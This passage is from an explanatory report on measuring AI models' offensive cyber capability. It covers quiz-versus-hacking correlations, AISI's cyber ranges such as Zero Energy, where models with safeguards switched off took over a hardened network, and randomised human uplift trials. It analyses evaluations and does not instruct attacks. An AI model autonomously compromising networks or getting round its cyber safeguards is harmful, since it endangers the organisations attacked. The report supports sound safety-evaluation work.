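*SECURE* (2024), the paper that introduced SECURE-CWET, reports that seven PhD students and seven security professionals averaged 78% on a sample of the test's questions. The model scored 85%, so it appears to know more of this material than trained people do, while its progress in hacking was mostly on beginners' puzzles. Across all the questions they answered, the professionals averaged 72% and the students 77%. With seven people in each group, the difference may be chance, but a test of practical skill should favour the professionals.

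### CAIBench and percentages that don't compare

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) combines quizzes, capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges and live contests. It reports success rates of about 70% on knowledge tests, 20–40% in multi-step attack and defence, and 22% against robots. The researchers conclude that there is a pronounced gap between knowledge and capability. They work for Alias Robotics, a security company that makes two of the tested models, alias0 and alias1.

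The 20–40% is a win rate from attack-and-defence contests, not a share of tasks completed. In these contests, two teams of AI agents receive identical vulnerable machines, and each attacks the other's while defending its own. In 20-minute matches against GPT-5, alias1 won on two of ten machines, tied on four and lost on four. A win rate depends on the opponent. If 40% of matches are ties, two equally good teams will each win 30%, whether both are beginners or world-class.

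The 22% comes from one model, alias1, which solved 6 of 27 robot tasks, so the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues attribute the low score to a shortage of robot-specific material in training data, so the score may reflect missing knowledge as much as an inability to apply it.

A model that scores 70% on a knowledge quiz and 22% on a hacking test isn't necessarily better at one than the other, because the tests may differ in difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75% of CAIBench's basic capture-the-flag tasks but only 46% of those from Cybench. Both sets have the same format, so most of the 29-point gap presumably comes from difficulty. A test builder could therefore widen or narrow the gap between knowledge and practical scores by choosing harder or easier hacking tasks. Guessing also raises multiple-choice scores but not hacking scores.

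Comparing several models on the same pair of tests avoids this problem, because every model faces the same difficulty. CAIBench has four models with results on both sides:

| Model | CyberMetric | SecEval | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89% | 72% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 70% | 28% |
| alias0 | 88% | 78% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 71% | 10% |

All four models scored within two points of each other on CyberMetric, yet the best solved three times as many Cybench tasks as the worst. Cybench scores correlate 0.12 with CyberMetric and −0.40 with SecEval, but neither figure is reliable, because a correlation across only four models has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. Alias1 is an enhanced version of alias0, yet it scored six points lower on SecEval while solving more than twice as many Cybench tasks. SecEval has over 2,000 questions, so the drop is larger than chance would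 normally produce. The Cybench gain might not be, because CAIBench used only about 35 Cybench tasks.

### The same questions without answer options

A fairer test of the gap keeps the content fixed and changes the format. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) used language models to extract techniques from 1,084 published solutions to competition puzzles and write a multiple-choice question about each technique. They then removed the options to make an open-ended version of each question, which gave them 1,996 matched pairs. Five student competitors answered a sample of both versions.

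| Test-taker | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.5% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.2% | 35.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 79.2% | 30.4% |
| Students | 63.3% | 32.7% |

Open-ended questions are harder for everyone, so the fall in the models' scores needs to be compared with the students' results. GPT-3.5 Turbo had 2.2 times the students' odds of a correct answer when given options, but only 1.1 times without them. The models' lead therefore depended heavily on the options, although there were only five students, and Ji and colleagues marked the students' open answers by hand while a language model marked the rest.

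The ranking of the models changed too. Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo scored less than a point apart with answer options, but Llama 3 was 15 points behind without them. Scores on the two formats had a correlation of 0.77 across all five models. The multiple-choice version separated the two weaker models from the three stronger ones, but did not show the large difference within the stronger group.

Open-ended questions still don't require the model to carry out a task. When Ji and colleagues read logs of models attempting real puzzles, they found many failures that had little to do with security knowledge. Models couldn't install a software library they needed, or wrote a complete script but couldn't fix its errors. One model identified the need to factor a large number but never tried an online database of known factors, and it ran out of time.

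Ji and colleagues then built an agent that had better tools and could look up relevant techniques, which raised the number of puzzles solved in one set from 39 to 73 out of 100. Switching to a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, added 11 more. Better tools and lookup can therefore nearly double a model's practical score without further training, while its score on a closed-book quiz would stay the same.

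### Larger samples of models

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) provides the best support for a link between written and practical scores. It uses principal component analysis to combine many scores into one weighted average that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. For 38 models, an average built from five general tests predicted the score on a sixth with a typical error of about 7 percentage points, compared with about 15 for predictions from release date alone.

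Pimpale and colleagues also ran 17 models on Cybench with one simple agent. They fitted an S-shaped curve that relates a model's Cybench score to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' replies. The curve relies on the assumption that a general rating can predict hacking results, but they measured their method's accuracy only on written tests. With an error of 7 points, the method could distinguish a model that scores 30% from one that scores 60%, but it could not reliably rank models a few points apart.

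Security quizzes have a lot in common. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 23 security tasks from eight question sets, none of them capture-the-flag. One component explained 95% of the variation. They take this to mean that most of the tasks separate strong models from weak ones along a single scale. The 95% figure may overstate this. They describe standardising the columns of a table with one column per model, and a component from such a table could largely reflect all ten models doing worse on the same tasks.

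*Safetywashing* (2024) reports that more capable models do better on the WMDP quizzes. It warns of the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking that two tests measure different things because they have different names. A score labelled "cyber" could mostly measure general ability.

The link looks weaker in *APTBench* (2025), which compared general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding with tests in which models act as software engineers or customer-service agents. Most of the correlations were weak and negative. This contradicts the view that all scores rise together, though similar models or a small sample can badly distort such correlations. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), for example, one score on an agent-safety benchmark correlated 0.85 with a general knowledge test among the first nine models, but only 0.16 once the sample grew to 20.

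Faulty scoring can also hide a real relationship. Berriche and colleagues found that one test recorded each reply only up to the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, so its answers were never recorded. Fixing the fault raised its score by 86 points. Another test limited replies to five tokens, below the minimum that GPT-5.4's hosting service accepted. When Berriche and colleagues raised the limit, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.3% to 81.4%.

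Standardising the scoring moved nine of the ten models by at least three places on at least one benchmark. The old and new rankings correlated between 0.42 and 0.73 for six of the eight benchmarks, but the correlation was 0.03 for SecEval and −0.47 for MMLU's computer security questions. If a benchmark's old ranking barely agrees with its new one, we can't expect the old ranking to match a ranking of models by hacking skill.

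xAI's cards contain a smaller discrepancy of this kind. Grok 4's score on a virology test is 0.60 in the first two cards and 0.55 in the third.

### How one ability could produce these results

General ability could explain much of this evidence, including some of the cases where knowledge and practice seem to separate. The logistic formula from item response theory shows how. Suppose that a single ability θ determines both scores, that a four-option quiz has difficulty 0, and that a set of hacking tasks has difficulty 4. With a correction for guessing, the expected scores are:

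quiz = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^−θ)

hacking = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − 4))

| Ability θ | Quiz score | Hacking score |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 34% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 63% | 2% |
| 2 | 91% | 12% |
| 4 | 99% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

Between θ = −2 and θ = 0, the quiz score rises by 29 points and the hacking score hardly changes, which resembles the Nova Premier result. Between θ = 2 and θ = 6, the hacking score rises by 76 points while the quiz score changes by less than nine. This resembles CAIBench, where models with nearly equal CyberMetric scores differed greatly on Cybench. This example has no gap between knowledge and skill, because θ alone determines both scores.

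If this picture is right, a quiz can identify models that are far too weak to hack anything. In principle it also ranks models correctly, but the differences among leading models are too small to measure reliably. The narrow range of their scores also makes the correlation between knowledge and practical scores look low within this group, an effect called range restriction.

If a single ability determined both scores, the stronger model would score higher on both tests, apart from chance. The reversal between alias0 and alias1 is therefore evidence against a single ability, though not strong evidence given the number of hacking tasks. The larger differences between GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview on two kinds of hacking test, described earlier, also suggest that more than one ability is involved.

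A quiz may also become worse at separating weak models from strong ones. Keppler and colleagues found that security knowledge improves less and less as models get larger, and that small models improved a lot within a year. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, slightly outscored GPT-5 on CyberMetric but solved about a third as many Cybench tasks.

### Separating capabilities from size

Scores on two tests can rise together because larger models tend to do better at everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined this effect using 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tests, none of them about security. The average correlation between two tests was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score predicted by the model's size, measured as its number of parameters (adjustable values). Size therefore explained some of the agreement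 between tests, but far from all of it.

Kearns's structured capabilities model has two layers:

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + the model's own deviation

test score = weighted sum of capabilities + noise

In the first equation, each capability can increase with model size, but models of equal size can still differ. In the second, each test score can depend on several capabilities, and a noise term accounts for faults such as wrong answer keys. Before fitting the equations, Kearns transformed the scores to account for guessing and for their flattening near the maximum.

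An ordinary analysis that left out both model size and the transformation had produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation the tests shared. The structured model replaced it with three main capabilities, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Counting and parsing simple formulas improved at relatively small sizes, recognising sarcasm and judging causes improved at larger ones, and tracking changes over many steps appeared mostly in the largest models. If security tests behave similarly, quizzes may draw mainly on capabilities that appear at smaller sizes, and long hacking tasks on ones that appear at larger sizes. Both scores would then rise with size, but quiz scores would rise first.

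The correction for guessing and flattening seems to be the main reason the dominant factor disappeared. Kearns credits the inclusion of size, but a version with the correction and without size found nearly the same three capabilities, at 41%, 37% and 14%. This result is a reason to apply the same correction to security quizzes, on which many models now score close to the maximum.

The structured model also predicted scores on held-out tests better than an earlier method in 12 of 19 cases. The average improvement was not statistically significant, and one test accounted for about 70% of it.

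The same idea can be applied to a quiz and a hacking test with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores would move together among models of equal general ability. If x is the quiz, y the hacking test and g a measure of general ability, it is:

partial r = (r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²))

Suppose the quiz and the hacking test correlate 0.80 across all models, and each correlates 0.85 with general ability. The partial correlation, controlling for general ability, is (0.80 − 0.7225)/0.2775 = 0.28. A developer could truthfully report the 0.80 as evidence that the quiz predicts hacking results, but 0.28 is the relevant figure for choosing between two models of similar general ability.

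Estimating this correlation would take far more data than developers have published. Even with 70 models, a correlation of 0.28 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.48. Researchers would also have to run all 70 with the same agent, token budget and safeguard settings, or they couldn't separate differences in skill from differences in elicitation.

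## How simulated networks test a whole attack

On a cyber range, a password that an attacker finds on one computer may be the only way into the next. An early mistake can therefore ruin every later step, and an attacker who misreads the network can spend hours on a machine that doesn't help them get further. Capture-the-flag tasks test little of this, because each puzzle is separate and usually has a single target.

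Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a private collection of simulated attacks, sorts hacking tests into three levels. A task-level test covers one skill, a path-level test requires one sequence of linked steps, and a campaign-level test offers several routes, so the model has to choose among them and recover from its own errors. Irregular builds its scenarios from real incidents, using diagrams of what an attacker needs before taking each step. Some scenarios include simulated employees who vary in how easy they are to fool.

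Irregular writes that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or fix problems they have caused. These failures suggest that single-task tests overestimate the risk, although Irregular concludes that the tests underestimate it. A model that solves puzzles but fails in a longer attack is less dangerous than its puzzle score suggests, unless a person is there to correct it.

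According to the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, many evaluations in 2023 consisted of graded questions and answers, but AISI skipped ahead to capture-the-flag tasks and later added cyber ranges.

### Counting steps and counting completions

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the network has about 20 machines in four sections. Its designers put in the weaknesses the attacker needs. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

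In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

These are two different scores, and they are useful at different levels of ability. Suppose a model has the same chance p of getting through every step, and a run ends at the first step it can't get past. Then:

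average steps completed = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

chance of completing the range = p³²

| Chance of getting through each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

An evaluator who made ten runs and counted only completions would probably see no difference between the models in the first two rows, although one gets more than twice as far as the other. Partial credit shows that difference. For models further down the table, completions are informative too, and they are closer to what an attacker wants.

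Both scores always rank the models in the same order in this simplified example, but they can disagree when models fail in different places. Suppose model A completes the range in three of ten runs and stops after step 10 in the other seven, while model B stops after step 25 every time. A averages (3 × 32 + 7 × 10)/10 = 16.6 steps and B averages 25, so B has the higher step score even though only A ever completes the range. A is more useful to an attacker working without help, but B might be more useful to a skilled person who could take over after step 25 and finish the attack.

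Mythos Preview's results show a milder version of this. Its ten runs averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and the three complete runs account for 96 of those. The seven incomplete runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. About four-fifths of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three runs it finished.

A step count also treats all steps as equal, although one may take a minute and another several hours. A model that completes five more easy steps will appear to have improved more than a model that completes one more very hard step.

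A few weeks later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the older version. GPT-5.5 also completed it in 3 of 10. The difference between the two Mythos Preview versions could be luck. If they were equally good and completed nine of their 20 runs in total, a gap of at least three completions would occur more than a third of the time. The newer version also completed a second range that the older one had failed to complete, which makes a real improvement more likely. Both versions had the same product name, so a published range score may not describe the version that customers later use.

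### Why failing Cooling Tower said little about industrial systems

The second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April 2026 because it got stuck in the range's ordinary office-type IT. AISI therefore warned against taking the failure as evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

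Unlike quiz questions, the steps of a simulated attack depend on each other, so a model that can't get past step 3 may never attempt step 4. Its score then doesn't measure its ability on the later steps. Even a range with a realistic industrial section won't measure industrial hacking if most runs end before reaching that section.

The reason a model stops can also be unclear. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model AISI had tested. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that such a result doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

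Evaluators could find out by starting some runs partway through and giving the model whatever it would have gained from the earlier steps. If GLM-5.2 then finished the range from step 13, one difficult step was probably the obstacle. If it stalled again, the weakness would be broader. These results would need a separate score, as with Cybench's guided runs.

GLM-5.2 also did worse on ranges than on shorter tasks, relative to other models. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, it matched models released four months earlier, but on the ranges it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. This suggests that linking steps together requires an ability that separate puzzles don't measure well. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow task results because it has few ranges.

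More runs would be affordable, since a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. But showing that a model can attack company networks in general requires more networks, which are slow to build.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, its hardest range, and published the first results on 1 December 2026. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network that has been through a security design review and has no intentionally planted route. The designers of The Last Ones, by contrast, put in a route for the attacker to find. An attacker on Zero Energy therefore doesn't get one of the biggest hints in capture-the-flag tasks, the guarantee that somebody has left a way in.

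*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) draws on the technical report to describe the network, which belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, protected internal traffic, and a dedicated computer for the most sensitive administrative work. The model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login details for the company's systems. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research section, and AISI gave it no further guidance.

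Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The five hours in Constantin's headline refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took almost three times as long. Some news coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, but that compares passing a test with building it, as Thesis9 notes, and doesn't show how AI attackers compare with human ones.

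Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so it was saturated the first time AISI used it, at least if the score is the share of runs solved. But GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast as the earlier Astra model and cost about 40% as much, which matters to an attacker with a deadline or a long list of targets. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret, because AISI acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

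GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence that it can solve this network reliably. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But the runs cover only one network, so they are weaker evidence about hardened networks in general. If all 12 runs depended on the same oversight by the designers, a network without it might have stopped them all.

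AISI found that the models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the network's services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A quiz can't test this kind of research, because whoever writes the question must already know the answer.

### What the limits of Zero Energy affect

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results are weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could get GPT-6.2 Astra to do. They still matter because attackers may find a way around the safeguards, and a model of similar ability may one day be free to download.

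The range had automated endpoint protection, software that watches individual computers for suspicious activity and can block it. No person or AI system was watching the whole network or responding to alerts, so the results are weaker evidence about attacks on a company with an active security team. Such a team might have had 15 hours to notice a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run and disconnect the machines involved. The model had no reason to try to stay hidden, so the range can't show whether it would have succeeded.

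AISI also turned off a group of Windows features that help protect login secrets from attackers, because they didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. The result is therefore weaker evidence about networks that use every Windows protection. This limit may be hard to remove, since it comes from simulating the computers instead of using physical ones.

The computers lacked security updates released from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The models may have benefited from flaws that a careful company would already have fixed, so the result is weaker evidence about organisations that install updates promptly than about the many that don't.

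Zero Energy had no cloud services, although most companies now use them for logins, storage or security. This limits how far the result generalises to ordinary companies. The direction of the error is unclear because, as Thesis9 points out, a smaller network gives an attacker fewer ways in but is also easier to navigate. A separate AISI experiment provides some evidence that models can handle cloud systems. One leading model discovered a five-step attack on a cloud set-up for less than £150 in tokens, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

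The network also had no real users who could fall for a fake email, reuse a password or report a computer behaving strangely. Scores on Zero Energy therefore don't measure how well a model deceives people, which is how many real attacks begin.

A mistake in the range's router settings weakens a more basic claim, that the models broke in from outside. The mistake let them reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. AISI says they effectively started from assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The runs are therefore good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from a favourable position, but much weaker evidence that they can get into one. The route was still realistic in one respect, because nobody planted the mistake and real networks contain mistakes too. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately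 in the next version.

The goal was also narrow. An attacker who controls a company's computers still has to find and steal valuable data, do damage, or stay in place for weeks. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an exercise in which a team from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, spent about three months simulating an attack on a real infrastructure organisation. In that time, somebody may change a password or replace a server, and the attacker has to adapt. A range run that ends within a day or two doesn't test the ability to adapt to such changes.

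Some of the limits may instead make the models look less capable than they are. The models had no internet access, and AISI thinks that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human steering the agent could have improved the results. AISI calls the results a floor. That is fair for Zero Energy, but not for attacks on real companies, where an active security team could push the success rate well below what AISI measured.

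Zorz adds that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The runs still suggest a large uplift for beginners, because a beginner with unrestricted access to GPT-6.2 Astra and AISI's software would need to do little more than start the program. Estimating the size of that uplift requires results from people working without the model.

### Ranges with commercial defences

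Simulated networks would be better tests if they included defenders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends including them and warns that models may soon saturate ranges of passive, vulnerable systems. AISI made a similar point in April, before it built Zero Energy.

Adding realistic defences is harder than installing a security product. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) built a range of eight machines protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, a widely used commercial product, to test AI agents that configure defences. The attacker was NodeZero, an automated penetration-testing product from Horizon3.ai, where both researchers work. Earlier ranges of this kind used open-source security software, which follows rules set by its operator. Defender also makes automatic decisions through a process that outsiders can't see.

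In early trials, alerts from previous runs built up until Defender rated the machines as high-risk. It then locked accounts, isolated machines and stopped the attacker's actions so quickly that several runs in a row produced almost no data. Prinos and Brush had to clear the old alerts after every experiment. An evaluator who didn't know this might have concluded that the attacker had become worse, when only Defender's risk rating had changed.

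RAND observed the opposite effect when one AI model used the progress another model had made on the same target, which saved it time and money. So what one run leaves behind on a range can make the next run harder or easier. Models can be compared fairly only if each starts from the same state.

Resetting the range between attempts also makes the test less realistic, because a company's defenders remember earlier attacks. Evaluators could measure how much a failed attempt hurts later ones by running several attempts without a reset and reporting them as one campaign.

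Defender's automatic responses also changed during the testing period. Two models tested a month apart might therefore face different defences, even if the evaluator changed nothing. Alternating between the models within the same week would reduce the problem. Repeating an old test years later to measure progress would be much harder than repeating a quiz.

Real defences may still not stop most attacks. Prinos and Brush cite a study of eleven commercial products in which most neither blocked nor recorded the majority of attacks. They also cite a four-year study of security teams that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which about 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, related to real attacks. So although a range without defenders makes attacks too easy, one whose defenders react to everything would make them too hard.

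### Open ranges

Most outside researchers can't run realistic ranges, because few are publicly available. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes an open one with 110 weaknesses in 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks containing 156 internal machines in total. The range tests two stages of an attack separately. In web exploitation, the agent must find and exploit a weakness in an application reachable from outside. In post-exploitation, it starts with a foothold inside a network and tries to extend its control.

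GPT-5.5 did best of the six AI systems in the study, solving 16.1% of the web exploitation tasks and 31.7% of the post-exploitation tasks. Separating the stages avoids the problem with Cooling Tower, because an agent that can't get in through a website still gets a score for what it can do inside. But neither score measures how often an agent could go all the way from the outside to full control.

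With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's success rates rose to 33.0% for web exploitation and 46.3% for post-exploitation. The web rate doubled while the post-exploitation rate rose by less than half, so not knowing where to look seems to have been a bigger obstacle on the web tasks than on the post-exploitation tasks. As with Cybench's guided scores, the increase doesn't measure uplift for beginners, who couldn't supply such hints.

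GPT-5.5 solved 31 of the 110 web tasks (28%) at least once in three runs. If its average success rate of 16.1% had applied equally to every task, it would have solved about 41% of them at least once (1 − 0.839³). It solved fewer because it tended to succeed on the same tasks and fail on the same ones, so extra attempts help an attacker less than the average implies. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 26% on the same measure. With 110 tasks, a two-point gap is too small to rank the two models, but both were clearly ahead of the other four systems, whose single-run or average scores were no higher than about 8%.

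GPT-5.5 is older than either Astra model and faced different tasks, which may explain why these scores look low beside the results on Zero Energy. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. In that test, it started with access to the network, and the designers had left a route to follow.

*AgentCyberRange* also reports that the agents found previously unknown weaknesses in popular software projects. These discoveries earned no points in the benchmark, but they are more direct evidence of real-world ability than the scores, because they show that the agents can find weaknesses in software used outside the test. They don't show that the agents could carry out the rest of a real attack, including reaching someone who runs the software and getting past any defences they have.

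## Trials that compare people with and without AI

An uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without AI, so it directly measures how much better they do with it. A cyber range can show that a model takes over a network alone, but not how much the model helps a person.

### Why random assignment matters

Each participant has two possible results, one with AI and one without, and researchers can observe only one of them. Somebody who has solved a challenge with AI can't forget the solution and try again alone. But if researchers assign AI access at random, the two groups will on average be equally skilled, patient and experienced, and similar in traits that nobody thought to measure. The group without AI then shows roughly how the other group would have done without it.

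If participants decide for themselves whether to use AI, the gap between the groups has two parts:

observed gap = average uplift of the AI users + head start of the AI users

The head start is the difference in how often the two groups would succeed if neither had AI. Suppose experts solve a task 60% of the time and beginners 10%, and AI helps neither. If 80% of the AI users are experts but only 20% of the others are, the AI users will solve it 50% of the time and the others 20%. The whole 30-point gap is head start, and the uplift is zero. Random assignment makes the head start zero on average, although a small trial can still have one by chance.

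Testing the same people before and after they get AI is a weaker alternative. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta did this with Llama 3 405B. Participants first attempted a hacking challenge with internet access, then a different one of similar difficulty with the model as well. Neither novices nor experts improved significantly. But everyone had the model second, so practice could have raised the later scores or tiredness lowered them. Meta could have dealt with both problems by randomising the order.

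Asking participants whether AI helped is even easier, but their answers aren't reliable. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports that in Meta's study, 71% of the inexperienced participants and 54% of the highly skilled ones felt that they learned faster or more efficiently with the model.

### Choices that decide what a trial measures

Randomisation makes the comparison fair, but researchers still have to decide what to compare. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity and other fields.

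The first problem is that real attackers won't sign up, so researchers recruit students or professionals, whose motives and habits differ from those of criminals. Participants' experience with AI matters as well as their experience with security. One interviewee expected little uplift for a person who had never used a chatbot, and possibly much more for the same person after six months of practice. Researchers can train everyone beforehand, but then they measure uplift only for trained users.

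The control group works without the AI being tested, and its other tools determine what the trial measures. If it has only web search, the trial measures what AI adds to search, while a control group with last year's free chatbots shows only what the new model adds to them. Keeping AI away from a control group is also getting harder, because search engines now include it and participants can open a chatbot on their phones. Suppose the true uplift is 18 points and a fifth of the control group secretly uses the AI, with the same benefit as everybody else. The trial will then show only 0.8 × 18 = 14.4 points. Some researchers hand out locked-down laptops, or let participants admit to cheating afterwards without penalty and then exclude their data.

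The interface matters because a person using a chatbot has to run each command and paste the error messages back, while an agent runs the commands itself. Time limits matter too, since an eight-hour trial can't detect help that takes a week to produce results. In a longer trial, though, the AI may change before the end. A researcher on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

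Participants also know whether they have AI, and this may affect how hard they try. Drug trials avoid this problem with a placebo, but there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot. Real attackers know that they have AI, so any extra confidence is part of the uplift they get. The lack of a placebo is therefore a flaw only when a trial is used to judge the quality of the model's answers.

Researchers also have to choose a task and an outcome to measure. Completing a whole attack is the most relevant outcome, but if nearly everyone fails, the trial shows almost nothing about whether AI helps. A trial that finds no uplift on one route into a network doesn't rule out uplift on another.

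### RAND's trial with 157 people

AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a trial with people less skilled than expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 157 participants, who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI models, which they used as chatbots. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours for the challenges.

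The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of linked questions that led to a complete attack. They covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software weaknesses.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. The estimated uplift in completing the chains was generally not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in speed.

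On the two harder chains, almost everyone failed with or without AI, so the difference in success rates would be near zero even if the people with AI got much further before failing. Progress on the separate questions is more informative. The novices' uplift was largest on the first questions of each chain, and Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as distinct from help with carrying out every step. They think AI gave novices some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. Such help could matter a lot outside the trial, because a beginner who gives up in the first hour won't become an attacker.

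### What a non-significant result means

By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if a gap at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when AI had no effect. A trial's power is its probability of finding a significant difference when the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires roughly this many people in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

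Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The factor 7.85 comes from the 5% threshold and the 80% target.

If 40% of novices complete the easiest chain without AI, an 18-point gain would raise that to 58%. The formula then gives 7.85 × (0.240 + 0.244)/0.0324 = 117, so a trial would need about 120 novices in each group. The RAND trial had 157 participants, and only some were novices. If half were, each group had about 39 novices, and the trial had only a 37% chance of detecting a true uplift of 18 points. Detecting the 5-point gain among technical participants would take about 1,500 people per group at the same starting rate.

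With 39 novices per group, the 95% confidence interval around the 18-point difference would run from about −4 to 40. AI might have made almost no difference to these novices or nearly doubled their success rate, so the non-significant result is not evidence that AI had no effect. A trial can show that uplift is small only if its whole interval lies close to zero.

It is also uncertain whether AI helps novices more than skilled people. On the assumptions above, the 13-point gap between 18 and 5 points has a margin of error of about 31 points either way. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 450 people in each of four groups, or about 1,800 in total. Aguirre and colleagues rightly describe their evidence for higher uplift among novices as limited. RAND also measured several chains at several skill levels, and with that many estimates, one or two may look large by chance.

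RAND's trial wasn't unusually small, since the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. A two-group trial of that size would detect an increase from 40% to 58% only about half the time.

### Comparing only the people who finished

Besides being noisy, the figure of 2.2 times faster may be biased, because it covers only novices who completed a challenge, and AI may have changed which novices did.

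Comparing completion times only among people who finish can understate how much AI helps, because random assignment makes only the full groups comparable. In a hypothetical trial, 40 of 100 people finish without AI, in an average of five hours. In the same-sized group with AI, 40 equally able people finish in an average of two hours, and 18 who would otherwise have failed finish in an average of seven. The average time with AI is (40 × 2 + 18 × 7)/58 = 3.6 hours, so AI users look 1.4 times as fast, even though the abler people became 2.5 times as fast and 18 more people succeeded.

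One solution is to include everyone and count each failure as the full eight hours. The averages are then 6.8 hours without AI and 5.4 with it. This measure mixes speed with the chance of success, but the comparison is fair.

Onboarding uplift creates a similar problem. If AI helps weaker novices get past the first question, the AI group at the second question includes people who would have dropped out without it. Comparing only the people who reached the second question could make the AI look less useful on later steps than it was.

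### How refusals affect uplift

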